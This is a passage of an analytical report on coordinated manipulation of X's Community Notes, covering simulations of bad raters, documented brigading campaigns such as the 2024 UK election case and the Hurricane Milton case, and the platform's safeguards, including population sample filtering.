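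With 20% bad raters, the proportion of the targeted side's notes that the algorithm published had fallen from about 20% to about 1%. With 25%, the notes it still published on that side were on average 55% less helpful than notes that deserved publication, compared with a gap of about 1% when all raters were honest. An attack on this scale would be hard to hide, because one side's notes would almost vanish while the other side's continued to appear. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for such a drop, but warn that the algorithm's estimates of which side a note belongs to become less reliable during the attack.

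Partial participation weakens the effect considerably. In further simulations, suppression stayed fairly low until about 20% of raters were bad and those raters misjudged the targeted notes around 80% of the time. A real campaign whose members follow instructions only occasionally would therefore need more people. These simulations used a single dataset for each combination of the two percentages, whereas the main results average over 100.

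The often-quoted lower figure of 5% comes from simulations that added bias among the honest raters. Truong and colleagues varied whether the raters' viewpoints were polarised and whether they rated mainly their own side's notes, mainly the other side's, or both equally. Depending on the combination, between 5% and 19% of raters had to be bad before the algorithm failed to publish 90% of the targeted helpful notes. Polarisation made the attack easier, as did bias towards rating either side's notes.

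These settings were all-or-nothing. Under full in-group bias, for example, raters rated only notes from their own side. Raters on X clearly lean toward some notes over others, but not that completely. The 5% figure therefore describes a platform where bridging has almost stopped working before any attack, and X probably lies between that and the unbiased case.

### Why the filter for unreliable raters fails

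X's algorithm has a filter meant to exclude bad raters. It compares each person's ratings with the final status of the notes and drops that person's ratings if fewer than two-thirds of them match. In the simulations, the filter removed almost all of the bad raters when they made up a small share of raters. Above a critical share, it stopped removing them, and the rest of the system failed at about the same point.

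The filter has no independent measure of a note's quality, so it checks votes against the note's final status, which those same votes produced. If only a few people vote dishonestly, the honest majority still decides the outcome, and the filter counts the dishonest votes as mistakes. Once there are enough dishonest votes to change the outcome, the filter starts to count them as correct and the honest votes as mistakes.

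Coordinated raters also have an advantage over indiscriminate ones because they vote honestly on everything outside their target, so most of their record may look normal. Truong and colleagues found that even when the filter removed a substantial share of the coordinated bad raters, most of the people it removed were honest. When they switched the filter off, the results hardly changed.

This filter is the only one of X's safeguards that the researchers examined. They counted a simulated note as published if it passed the two basic tests on its intercept and factor, leaving out the live platform's further checks. Their results are good evidence that this filter offers little protection against a large group. The results don't show whether X's tools for detecting accounts that vote together would have caught the bad raters, though a fifth of the population voting down the same side's notes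 would give those tools a lot of evidence.

### Removing the most active raters

Nudo and colleagues deleted real ratings instead of simulating raters or adding votes. They started with X's complete public record up to 2 December 2025, which contains more than 2.2 million notes, about 1.3 million raters and about 184 million ratings. They removed all ratings by the 10 most active raters and reran the published production code on the rest. They repeated this with larger groups, up to the 10,000 most active raters.

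On Community Notes, about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings. The average rater has cast about 140 votes, while the researchers' statistical cutoff for the most active group is 4,232. The most active raters also tend to return to the same people's posts. Among posts whose authors' political side the researchers knew, a typical rater in this group judged notes on posts by around 430 different authors, compared with 970 if the choice had been random.

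The most active tenth of raters in this political sample was also the most polarised. The researchers inferred each person's leaning from whether they endorsed or rejected notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. Many less active raters had mixed records, but the two camps stood further apart among the most active, and the balance shifted toward the Republican side. Because the measure reflects how people voted on notes, someone who often sees misleading posts from one party could appear partisan without being so.

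With every rating included, 152,565 notes had "helpful" status. After the researchers removed a very small group of top raters, that number fell by 4,587, or 3%, and the number of notes with "not helpful" status fell by 7,768. The paper's text gives the size of the group as 10 people, but the chart's axis is labeled 100, so 100 is the safer figure to use. The declines are net changes, so more than 4,587 notes may have lost "helpful" status while others gained it.

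Removing 10,000 raters had a much larger effect. Of all the notes rated "not helpful" before or after the removal, 69% were rated that way both times. If the before and after groups were the same size, about 18% of the notes in each would be missing from the other. The 10,000 raters were only about 0.77% of the 1.3 million total. The paper gives roughly 0.007% because of a misplaced decimal point.

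These results don't show that anybody manipulated the system. The very active raters may be sincere volunteers, and nothing in the study indicates that they coordinate. It is also unclear how much of the change is due to who these raters are and how much to the number of ratings removed. Removing even 100 of them deletes at least several hundred thousand ratings, and some notes close to a threshold would switch status after any change of that size. Deleting the same number of ratings at random would provide a useful comparison, but Nudo and colleagues don't report doing this. Without that comparison, there isn't enough evidence to claim that the system depends on a few polarised people.

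The study also overestimates how many notes would change on the live platform. X locks a note's status after two weeks, but the researchers had to remove that lock to rescore all the notes. They acknowledge that they could not reproduce every feature of the live system or predict how other raters would respond if the busiest ones left.

Still, unlike the other two, the study runs the full published scoring code on X's real ratings, so its results reflect more of the system's safeguards than the replay of the core algorithm or the simulations do. This makes it harder to attribute the finding that a hundred people or fewer can make a difference of thousands of notes to missing safeguards. But a manipulator would have to be as active as these people to have the same reach, and X already recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters to limit this kind of influence.

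### From a share of the platform to a number of votes

Truong and colleagues' percentages can seem alarming or reassuring, depending on the number of raters they are applied to. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters at the time of their work, and 12% of that is about 138,000 people. No known campaign has come close to this size. If the result is read as a forecast of how many people would have to conspire against Community Notes, it suggests that the system is quite safe.

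For a single note, the same percentages amount to very few people.

| Share of raters | All raters on X | Raters in the simulation | Ratings on an average simulated note | Ratings on a note with 26 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58,000 | 540 | 5 | 1 |
| 12% | 138,000 | 1,290 | 11 | 3 |
| 20% | 231,000 | 2,150 | 18 | 5 |

The simulated notes had an average of 92 ratings, so the shares in the table correspond to between 5 and 18 hostile votes on an average note. Selvam and colleagues found a similar scale, with many notes needing fewer than ten votes each to change. The two studies seem to disagree mainly because one reports votes per note and the other reports a share of the population.

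The two right-hand columns do not give thresholds for any particular note. A well-liked note can take more hostile votes to suppress than a borderline one, and suppressing every helpful note from one side means suppressing even the most popular ones. In the simulations, the bad raters also affected the algorithm's estimates for everybody else, which a few votes on one note would not do.

An organised group doesn't need 138,000 members, mainly because contributors to Community Notes can choose what to rate, so 11 people can all rate the same note. In the simulations, each rater's votes fell on notes at random, apart from any preference for one side. The bad raters couldn't gather on a target, so an average note got 11 of them only when they made up 12% of all raters.

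The uneven activity that Nudo and colleagues document further reduces the number of accounts needed, even for a campaign against a whole side. Truong and colleagues picked their bad raters at random, so most were people who rarely rate. If the dishonest raters were among the most active, far fewer could supply the same share of ratings. In the later dataset, 12% of the raters would be about 156,000 people, but about 5,200 people with 4,232 ratings each would account for 12% of the 184 million ratings. Truong and colleagues did not simulate this case, and very active accounts with a shared target would also be easier to notice.

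A campaign with a narrow aim could be much smaller still. Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes* reports that a group worked to remove notes from Conservative Party accounts during the 2024 UK election. The group was associated with unusual losses of notes on 84 posts. Its size relative to X's million raters hardly matters, because such a group only needs enough members on each targeted note to outweigh the people who have rated it so far.

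A coordinated group may need to outweigh other raters only briefly. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes appeared on average 65.7 hours after the original post, and Nudo and colleagues estimated that most posts get their attention within about 72 hours. A few hostile votes that delay a note by another day could therefore keep most of the post's readers from seeing it, even if later ratings restore the note.

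## Has organised manipulation been found on real platforms?

Journalists and researchers have documented one form of organised manipulation, in which groups coordinated to vote down published notes on X. In several cases the notes then disappeared. It is much harder to show that the groups caused this, because many notes disappear without any known campaign. There seems to be no public example of the more elaborate attack, in which accounts build up a record as members of the opposing side and then fake agreement.

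### How often notes disappear anyway

X keeps recalculating a note's score after publishing it, so testing a claim that a group brought notes down requires knowing how often notes normally lose their status. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared.

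The odds that a note disappeared were about 18% higher if the post was on a political topic and about 22% higher if the post's author was verified. They were about 16% lower for notes on posts by right-leaning authors than for notes on posts by left-leaning authors.

The researchers also compared the four hours before a note appeared with the four hours after. They sorted raters by how closely their past ratings matched those of the note's author. For each 15-minute interval, they measured the "leaning" of the votes, defined as the number of "helpful" votes minus "not helpful" votes.

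| | Notes that stayed up | Notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 30,580 | 13,202 |
| Average number of ratings per note | 175 | 201 |
| Immediate rise in the number of ratings after display | 17% | 90% |
| Change in leaning among raters similar to the author | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| Change in leaning among raters dissimilar to the author | −0.01 | −0.08 |

Notes therefore often get a sudden burst of ratings, some of them hostile, when they become visible, especially notes that later disappear. Someone who saw only the burst could easily mistake it for an organised attack.

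Dissimilar raters cast only 7.9% of the ratings in this eight-hour window. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without these raters, the estimated helpfulness of the disappeared notes rose more than that of the notes that stayed up. They conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic voting rather than poor quality. The rerun supports this only in part, because removing the people who dislike a note will generally raise its score whether their objections are partisan, coordinated or correct. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

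### Five accounts in the 2024 UK election

The best-documented political case comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. It identified five accounts that worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party and its candidates. Two of the five were active almost only during the election.

The accounts voted down 97% of the corrective notes on the posts the group wanted to protect. They also regularly wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which contributors can use to argue that a post isn't misleading, and some of these had identical text. Indicator reports that the posts lost visible notes at a higher rate than usual, although the group didn't always succeed and some of its objections had merit. Nobody has established who ran the accounts, so they may have been one person's Sybil accounts or a small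 brigade.

The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of coordination, because loyal Conservatives might reject nearly every correction of their party's posts without consulting anyone. Some openly resented the notes. While Sunak was prime minister, a newspaper sympathetic to the party appealed to Elon Musk, who owns X, to curb the many notes on Conservative accounts, according to The London Economic's *Tories upset over bombardment of community notes*. The repeated wording and the accounts that became active for one election are better evidence, since independent partisans would be less likely to produce either.

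Whether five accounts could have brought down many notes depends on how many other people had rated those notes. If the plain fire-station note has only favourable ratings, split evenly between the two camps, and penalties are left out, five hostile votes from one end lower its intercept by 0.17 when it has 20 other ratings, but by only 0.02 when it has 200. The displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues followed eventually collected 183 ratings on average. Five accounts could therefore do real damage to a note soon after it appeared, or to one already close to the threshold, but would hardly affect a popular note with hundreds of ratings. The accounts' "No Note Needed" notes may also have persuaded other raters to vote the same way, which would have given the group more influence than five votes.

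A fair comparison would start with posts from the same Conservative accounts and the same weeks that the group did not target. The group may have concentrated on posts where it thought the notes were weakest, and those notes might have disappeared anyway, so researchers would also need to match notes by their score and number of ratings before the five accounts voted. Labour's posts are less suitable for comparison because they had fewer notes. The Independent's *Tories censured for sharing misleading information on social media* reports a campaign group's count in which leading government and Conservative accounts had attracted almost five times as many notes as the opposition.

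A more direct test would delete the five accounts' ratings from X's public data and rerun the scoring code, much as Nudo and colleagues did with the most active raters. If a note stayed above the threshold without those ratings but fell below it with them, the five accounts' ratings caused the drop. The test would still miss the influence of the group on other people's ratings, but it would separate notes the accounts could have brought down themselves from notes that were already failing.

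Indicator's case is also weak evidence about which side manipulates more. The group protected a right-of-centre party, but across the platform, notes on left-leaning authors' posts disappeared more often. Investigators find the campaigns they happen to look for. Five accounts are also far too few to produce the collapse in one side's published notes that Truong and colleagues saw in simulations.

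### Public calls to vote a note down

Some campaigns are easy to find because the organisers recruit in public. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University searched Telegram for phrases such as "please rate this community note" and published the results in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). The search found the appeal by the channel Shadow of Ezra, which concerned a note correcting the channel owner's own post on X. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code word for methamphetamine in a recorded phone call.

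The Tow Center found at least twenty other requests of this kind, from Shadow of Ezra and a second channel called The General. The requests are good evidence that the channels intended to organise votes, but there is much less evidence that they succeeded. The article describes the outcome of only this one request, and since nearly a third of displayed notes disappear anyway, the loss of that note could easily be a coincidence. Measuring the effect would require following all the notes that the channels targeted and comparing them with notes on the same people's posts that the channels didn't target.

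A case from October 2024 has better timing evidence. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event" and asked followers to vote down the note correcting the claim. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, plotted the votes hour by hour. Its report, *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), describes a surge of "not helpful" ratings within an hour of the appeal, after which the note disappeared.

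The paper's explanation, that the appeal likely caused the removal, seems the most reasonable. The main alternative is the ordinary burst of ratings that follows a note's appearance. A chart that starts when the note is displayed cannot distinguish the two, but one that also marks the appeal can show whether the hostile votes began only after it. The case would be stronger if notes on the influencer's other posts showed no such surge at the same age.

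De la Fuente and colleagues also counted 24 occasions in 2024 on which the political commentator Jackson Hinkle asked his followers to vote down notes on his posts. Half of these posts no longer have visible notes, though the researchers say it is difficult to identify the cause in each instance. The sample is also small. If each appeal concerned a different post with one note, and each note had the average 30.2% chance of disappearing anyway, twelve or more of the 24 would disappear about 3% of the time. A higher rate is quite possible for a prominent political account, and at 40% the same result would occur about 21% of the time. The result could therefore be strong evidence that the appeals worked or hardly any, depending on the normal rate for posts like Hinkle's, which nobody has published. Researchers could estimate it from his noted posts that had no appeal. There should be plenty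 of these, since he received the twelfth-highest number of notes of any author in ISD's data.

Public appeals also make it hard to distinguish a brigade from an interested audience. A follower who votes as instructed without reading the note is engaging in coordinated manipulation. Another may learn of the note from the same appeal, read it and sincerely find it unhelpful. Both cast the same vote within the same hour. Even if every rating is honest, the appeal can skew the result by changing who rates the note.

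Smaller groups can coordinate in private. In 2023, WIRED interviewed a member of a group of about 25 contributors who coordinated their activity on Community Notes. The member's account is direct evidence that the group existed, which voting patterns can't provide, but it doesn't show how many notes the group affected. Twenty-five people voting together on a note would be enough to change the outcome for many of the notes in Selvam and colleagues' calculations. Measuring whether this group voted together would require its members' account names and a list of the notes they chose.

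### Claims with less evidence behind them

ActiveFence, a company that sells tools for detecting online manipulation, examined 2,018 social media posts for *Hijacking Community Notes* (2025). The posts promoted content from Pravda, a network of propaganda sites linked to Russia, and 156 of them had notes. Only about 19 of the notes (12%) supported Pravda's content, and about 11 of those (58%) showed signs of coordinated or deceptive behaviour.

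Some of the signs are also ambiguous. ActiveFence treats the letters "NNN" as a placeholder left over from a template, but contributors commonly use them to mean "No Note Needed". Nearly identical wording on several posts is more suspicious, although one enthusiastic contributor could paste the same text repeatedly. The analysis mostly concerns the text of notes rather than their ratings, so it gives investigators a lead but no evidence that anyone changed a bridging-based score.

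Musk made a much broader claim in February 2025, writing that governments and "legacy media" were increasingly gaming Community Notes and that he was working to fix it. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk wants to 'fix' Community Notes on X* (2025), his post also disputed a poll that gave the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, an approval rating of 57%. Musk argued that Zelensky controlled the poll, so it couldn't be credible. Even if he was right, this would show at most that contributors had relied on a bad source, not that a government had arranged their votes. X holds account records that could support such an accusation, but Musk's post didn't cite any.

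During the 2024 US presidential campaign, the conservative outlet The Federalist alleged in *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (2024) that Kamala Harris's campaign was using a server on the chat platform Discord to organise volunteers to keep unwelcome notes off X. Another conservative outlet, The Daily Wire, reported in *How The Kamala Camp Is Reportedly Manipulating The Internet To Fake Support* that Musk had opened an investigation, but no result appears to be public. Messages from such a server could show that organisers gave instructions, as the Telegram posts do. To show that the instructions had an effect, an investigator would have to match them with ratings on particular notes and compare what happened to those notes with what happened to similar notes that the volunteers ignored.

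### Accounts that pose as the other side

All of these campaigns and allegations involve people pushing their own opinions. No public case seems to show anyone building up sock puppets to pass as the opposing side and then using them to fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues showed that this method could work but did not report a campaign that used it.

An influencer on X who writes as Vigilant Fox alleged in *EXPOSED* that one contributor, or possibly a small team, was behind at least 16 accounts. The evidence includes notes from two of these accounts that cite the same three sources on the same post. Two strangers who look up the same claim could easily find the same sources, and Vigilant Fox has a stake in the matter because the accounts had repeatedly written notes on the influencer's own posts. If the allegation is true, these Sybil accounts all argued for one side and did not forge agreement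 between opposing viewpoints.

A tactic closer to forged agreement uses new accounts. Mahadevan, a media expert at the journalism institute Poynter, says in DW's *Fact check* that troll farms have learned to flood the system with new accounts, which X assumes are unbiased because they have rated so few notes. This is consistent with the algebra, but Mahadevan doesn't identify a particular campaign that used the tactic.

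De la Fuente and colleagues searched Community Notes data from March 2024 to March 2025 for foreign influence operations and found no strong evidence of effective manipulation. They did find dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated sites in notes with "helpful" status. But a contributor may cite a propaganda site to criticise it, so these references don't show who wrote the notes or why people rated them helpful.

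The lack of a known case is not very reassuring. Successfully faked agreement looks like broad support, so the victims may have no reason to complain about coordination. X's public data identify raters by pseudonym and omit phone numbers and other account records that would reveal a common owner. An outsider could search for accounts that almost always rate like one camp and then side with the other on the same few notes. But an honest person with an unusual opinion on one subject would fit that description, and so would a group of friends who share it.

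It is also possible that nobody has tried to fake agreement between opposing sides. Doing so is worth the extra work mainly to someone who wants a note to appear. The documented campaigns mostly involve people trying to protect their own posts, so it isn't surprising that they chose the simpler method.

### The Los Angeles mayoral rumour

In June 2026, dozens of accurate notes failed on X without any evidence of a campaign against them. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June, posts claimed that officials had added 24,000 ballots to the count and that none were for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt.

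The claim came from a one-minute gap between two updates by the Associated Press's automated feed. On the night of 3 June, the feed updated the totals of one group of candidates, including the incumbent Karen Bass, and then those of a group that included Pratt. Somebody took a screenshot between the updates. Across both, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass's 12,850. A federal prosecutor from the Trump administration examined the county's records and called the claim false.

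Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours, downloaded the relevant notes on 10 June and counted 60 notes on 29 posts, which together had about 25 million views (DiResta, 2026, *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*). Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 reached "helpful" status.

NoteTracker, a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University, classed nearly all of the accurate notes that failed as having deadlocked raters rather than too few ratings. DiResta attributes the deadlock to partisanship. She argues that people committed to believing the election was stolen could in effect veto a basic fact-check, but she doesn't allege that anyone organised them.

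In the fire-station example, such a veto would mean that eight critics of the mayor rate an accurate note helpful and eight supporters rate it not helpful. Without penalties, the note's intercept is 0.16, whether the supporters followed instructions from a Telegram channel or decided independently. The insulting note had the same intercept, so one can't tell from the score whether a note failed because it was unfair or because one camp refused to accept a fact.

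The complete failure in Los Angeles was not very unusual either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has been in a legal dispute with Musk, studied false or misleading election claims on X in 2024. It found 229 posts for which contributors had proposed accurate notes, but X displayed notes on only 20 of them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Elon Musk says X users fight falsehoods* (2024). At that rate, 29 unrelated posts would all go without a displayed note about 7% of the time. The Los Angeles posts all repeated one rumour and attracted similar audiences, so their notes were likely to succeed or fail together, which made the chance of a complete failure higher than 7%.

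Later cases were broadly similar. DiResta checked more than a hundred notes on posts that spread a false rumour about the politician James Talarico, and about 2% had "helpful" status (Agents of Influence, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). In October 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard examined 189 posts with false claims about the US midterm elections and found notes on 13 of them (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims*, 2026). That sample may include posts for which nobody proposed a note, so the result doesn't measure deadlock alone.

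None of this rules out a campaign in Los Angeles. Many of the accounts that spread the rumour had large followings, and some of their followers may have agreed to vote notes down. But partisan disagreement is enough to explain the result, so showing coordination would require evidence that such disagreement would not produce by itself.

### Do people game their ratings when the stakes are real?

Even without an organised campaign, individuals may give ratings they don't believe because they know the ratings affect what others see. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested this with a survey experiment on trust in news sites.

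The researchers recruited Americans through an online panel, and 984 completed the survey. Each participant saw the names of 30 websites from a list of 89 and rated how much they trusted each one on a five-point scale. Of the 30, ten were mainstream outlets, ten were "hyper-partisan" sites with misleading coverage, and ten published mostly false stories. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that they would share the overall results with Facebook, with the aim of showing more people content from highly trusted sites. This gave those participants a reason to exaggerate their trust in sites that favoured their own party.

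Knowing that their answers might matter made no significant difference to how well participants distinguished good sites from bad ones. On average, participants rated mainstream sites 0.74 points higher than the others. This gap was 0.02 points smaller in the informed group, well within the margin of error, though the true reduction could be as large as about 0.13 points, or roughly a sixth of the gap. For 60 of the sites, the correlation between participants' ratings and those of professional fact-checkers was 0.87 in the uninformed group and 0.88 in the informed group.

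Among the informed participants, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in the same site did grow slightly, as one would expect if some people were answering strategically. Because both parties shifted by about the same amount, the changes cancelled out in the average. The researchers hadn't planned this test in advance, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), so it deserves some caution.

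Opposing exaggerations would cancel out less well on Community Notes. Suppose both camps give a note an average rating of 0.8, and strategic voting then raises one average to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.7. In the simple example, the note intercept stays the same, but the line is no longer flat. A larger shift could tilt the line past the limit on the note factor, even though both camps exaggerated equally.

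The experiment is reassuring about casual gaming by individuals, but it didn't test organised manipulation. Epstein and colleagues chose the participants, who couldn't pick which sites to rate or coordinate their answers. Each answer was also one of hundreds to a general question about trust. A volunteer who sees an embarrassing note on a favourite politician's post the week before an election has a stronger motive to manipulate the score, and their vote may count for much more. The researchers warn that people might take their influence more seriously if a platform ran the survey.

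### Separating coordination from shared opinion

The rating data contain votes, times and pseudonyms, but don't record why people voted as they did. To infer coordination from these data, investigators have to show that the accounts behaved more alike than people with the same opinions would if they acted independently.

Overlap between raters can easily be mistaken for coordination. If the same fifty accounts vote down notes on twenty posts by one politician, they may belong to a secret group, or they may all follow that politician. Nudo and colleagues found that very active raters return to the same authors' posts far more often than chance would predict. It would therefore be more useful to compare suspected accounts with others that hold similar opinions and follow the same people than with raters picked at random from the whole platform.

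Controlled tests can solve this problem because the researchers know what they changed. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) uses "matched clean twins", in which accounts have the same participation histories but there is no manipulation, so any difference between the two versions must come from the manipulation. Real campaigns have no such twin, and the closest substitutes are comparing the targeted notes with others that looked equally likely to survive before the suspected votes arrived, and rerunning the algorithm without those votes.

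Timing can help if something outside the data shows when coordination would have started. The Hurricane Milton case is relatively persuasive because the public appeal has its own timestamp, separate from the note's appearance. A private group leaves no such marker, and its members can spread their votes over several hours. The most convincing evidence would combine messages that assign targets, the ratings of the people who received them, and a set of similar notes that nobody targeted. No public case has all of this yet.

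Outsiders can't look for organised manipulation on Meta's and TikTok's versions because they lack the notes and ratings. The Oversight Board has warned that AI will make it easier to create and run networks of manipulative accounts, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. If a group were already voting notes down on Facebook or TikTok, the public would probably learn of it only from the company, a member of the group or a careless appeal for votes.

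## Which safeguards do platforms use, and what does each one stop?

X adds checks to the matrix factorisation that govern who may rate, whose ratings count and when a note can appear. Most of these checks can only hold a note back, so they help against forged agreement. But the campaigns that journalists and researchers have documented mostly tried to vote notes down, and only a few of the checks help against that.

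### Who may rate

To join Community Notes, a person needs a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. According to Selvam and colleagues, the number must come from a carrier that X trusts. X then admits eligible applicants in random batches. These rules make Sybil accounts harder to set up, because an operator needs a separate number for each account and then has to wait.

The rules don't stop a brigade, whose members already have phones and old accounts, or an operator who is willing to pay and plan ahead. Random admission delays some of a group's members but doesn't keep them out permanently. If X admitted one in five applicants in a given month, a group of fifty would get about ten accounts in, and the other forty would stay in the queue. The rules also keep out honest newcomers and people who can't get a number from a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues point out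 that stricter verification would raise the price of an account but exclude more legitimate contributors.

### Whose ratings count

After people start rating, X drops the votes of those who disagree too often with the final status of notes. A 2024 version of X's guide adds that, for notes written since May 2022, a vote counts toward a person's record only if they cast it before the note first received a status other than "needs more ratings". If the note later switches between "helpful" and "not helpful", the deadline moves to the time of the switch. Without this rule, an account could earn a good record by agreeing with results that were already public.

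A late vote doesn't affect the voter's record, but it still affects the note. People can therefore vote down a note that is already on display without risking their standing, unless the note goes all the way to "not helpful". To make it disappear, they only need to push it back to "needs more ratings". The filter is therefore a weak defence against the most common kind of documented campaign, and it also failed against large groups in Truong and colleagues' simulations. It also harms honest raters, who made up most of the people it removed in the simulated coordinated attacks.

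X also looks for raters whose votes coincide too often to be independent. According to Selvam and colleagues, X can then either drop the suspicious ratings or rerun the matrix factorisation without them and look for notes whose intercepts change a lot. The second option does less harm to raters X has flagged by mistake, because it affects only notes that depended heavily on their votes.

This safeguard addresses the two-phase attack most directly, because it can expose accounts that an operator reuses. Dropping hostile ratings can also restore a note that a brigade has voted down, which most of the other checks can't do.

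Detection is much harder when a group votes together only once. If an influencer asks followers to rate a single note, the people who respond may have no earlier targets in common. Repeated appeals, like the 24 by Jackson Hinkle, should leave a clearer pattern if the same followers respond each time. But sincere followers of one politician can produce the same pattern.

### Extra conditions on the score

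One check limits the influence of the most active raters, whether or not they are sincere. X recalculates each note's intercept without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that scores too low in this version needs more ratings. X had about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, according to a submission to the Oversight Board (2025), so 0.1% would be about 1,300 people.

This safeguard offers no protection against a few new Sybil accounts. If an operator has ten accounts that have each cast 100 ratings to establish a viewpoint, each is less active than the average rater, who has cast about 140. Even after rating twenty target notes, the accounts would be far below the top 0.1% of raters by activity. The safeguard also disadvantages the most dedicated honest volunteers, whose support may not be enough to publish a note.

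X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the main line of disagreement. This stops a note from appearing when only one side has seen it. It also makes it slightly harder to fake agreement on notes with few ratings. Without penalties, if only two real critics of the mayor had rated the insulting fire-station note, three accounts posing as critics would have been enough to make it appear. The minimum raises that number to four.

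But as Selvam and colleagues acknowledge, the two-phase attack already places accounts on both sides, so the minimum forces an attacker to add only a few more. Even when raters are honest, the minimum delays notes on subjects that few people follow, and it can cause deadlock if one camp refuses to accept an accurate note.

The minimum protects against false support, but there is no equivalent for false opposition, so a note can fail without any disapproval from one of the camps. The label "not helpful" has some protection. Under one of X's published rules, a note receives that label when at least three raters on each side have rated it and the average rating is 0.4 or lower on each side and 0.3 or lower across the two. A single camp can't meet this condition, but a group that only wants to hide a note doesn't need the label.

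The higher threshold of 0.50 for notes with many critical tags makes agreement considerably harder to forge. In the simplified fire-station example without penalties, the forger needs seventeen accounts at the critics' end instead of nine to publish the insulting note. Real critics could therefore resist the forgery by tagging what is wrong with the note as well as voting against it.

The higher threshold would also make blocking easier. The plain note, with eight favourable votes from each camp, could withstand seven hostile votes at 0.40 but only three at 0.50. A brigade would benefit if it could trigger the rule with its own tags, which depends on how X weighs them against other raters' tags. A note with a real sourcing problem would be easier to block whether or not the brigade could do this, and arguably it should be.

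### Asking a sample of raters

Selvam and colleagues developed another check, population sample filtering, which X has deployed. X uses notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed to ask selected people to rate notes. Other ratings come from people who happen to see a note or go looking for it. The filter calculates a second score from the requested ratings alone. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note as helpful.

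In the fire-station example without penalties, nine accounts posing as critics raise the insulting note's intercept to 0.42. If X had solicited ratings from four supporters and four real critics, those ratings alone would give an intercept of 0.16. The gap of 0.26 suggests that the volunteers who rated the note are unlike the people X asked. The plain note, which everybody likes, scores 0.66 either way.

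Selvam and colleagues use a sampling rate of 1% as an illustration. If X invites each eligible rater with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one of ten colluding accounts receives an invitation is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096*

or about 10%. A single invited account would usually be too few anyway. To have ten accounts in the sample on average, a manipulator would need 1,000 accounts, which would raise the paper's estimate of $30.50 per note to about $3,000. Even then, the chance of ten or more invitations would be only about 54%. A manipulator who wanted a 95% chance would need around 1,570 accounts.

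Anybody can still rate any note under this system. Volunteers' ratings still count toward the main score, and a note can collect them as quickly as before. The sample is only a check on the result. Letting only invited people rate notes would protect the score in the same way, but it would discard most of the ratings that help notes get published.

Random invitations also stop the members of a small group from all choosing the same target. A manipulator must control a substantial share of the people who respond, as in Truong and colleagues' simulations, rather than a few votes on one note.

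If all 1.3 million contributors were eligible, a 1% sample would contain 13,000 people, but most of them might ignore the invitation. The table assumes that 26 honest people respond, along with every colluding account that X invites.

| Colluding accounts | Chance that X invites at least one | Average number invited | Their share of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 4% |
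| 350 | 97% | 3.5 | 12% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | 10 | 28% |

With this low response rate, 350 accounts would provide 12% of the responses. If everybody responded, providing 12% would take more than 150,000 accounts. A random sample therefore protects much less well if honest people rarely answer, although 350 accounts is still far more than are needed for most notes without the filter.

Honest notes can also fail the check by chance when only a few solicited ratings arrive. Suppose 80% of each camp would rate the plain note helpful, which gives it an intercept of 0.46 without penalties. If X receives one solicited rating from each camp, there is a 36% chance that at least one is "not helpful", which would make the solicited-only score 0.16 or lower.

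The penalties on large estimates make this worse because they have a larger effect on notes with few ratings. With the 2022 intercept penalty, scaled to the January 2025 average of about 69 ratings per note, a note with 26 favourable ratings split evenly between the camps and no unfavourable ones would have an intercept of 0.47. Four favourable solicited ratings would produce an intercept of only 0.18 under the same penalties. X would have to allow for this difference to avoid blocking good notes.

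Selvam and colleagues do not state how large a gap triggers the filter or the minimum number of solicited ratings it needs. When few responses have arrived, X could wait for more, which would delay the note, or skip the check, which would leave an opening for manipulation. It could also tolerate a larger gap, which would let more forgeries through.

The calculation also depends on random selection. According to a 2024 guide by X, the company's feed and alerts favored notes on recent posts that it expected to receive many likes and reposts. They left out posts that the rater couldn't see, such as those from accounts they had blocked. If the filter uses invitations with the same restriction, people who have blocked a divisive politician won't be in the sample for that politician's posts. The sample would then underrepresent one camp's strongest opponents, although this probably matters less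 than a low response rate.

Population sample filtering is the most convincing of X's defences against forged agreement, because a manipulator can't overcome it just by coordinating better. However, it doesn't help suppressed notes. If a brigade has pushed a note's score down to 0.30, a score of 0.60 among solicited raters won't get it published. The solicited ratings could in principle reveal suppression too, but X would have to use them to publish notes as well as block them.

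### Waiting periods and the two-week lock

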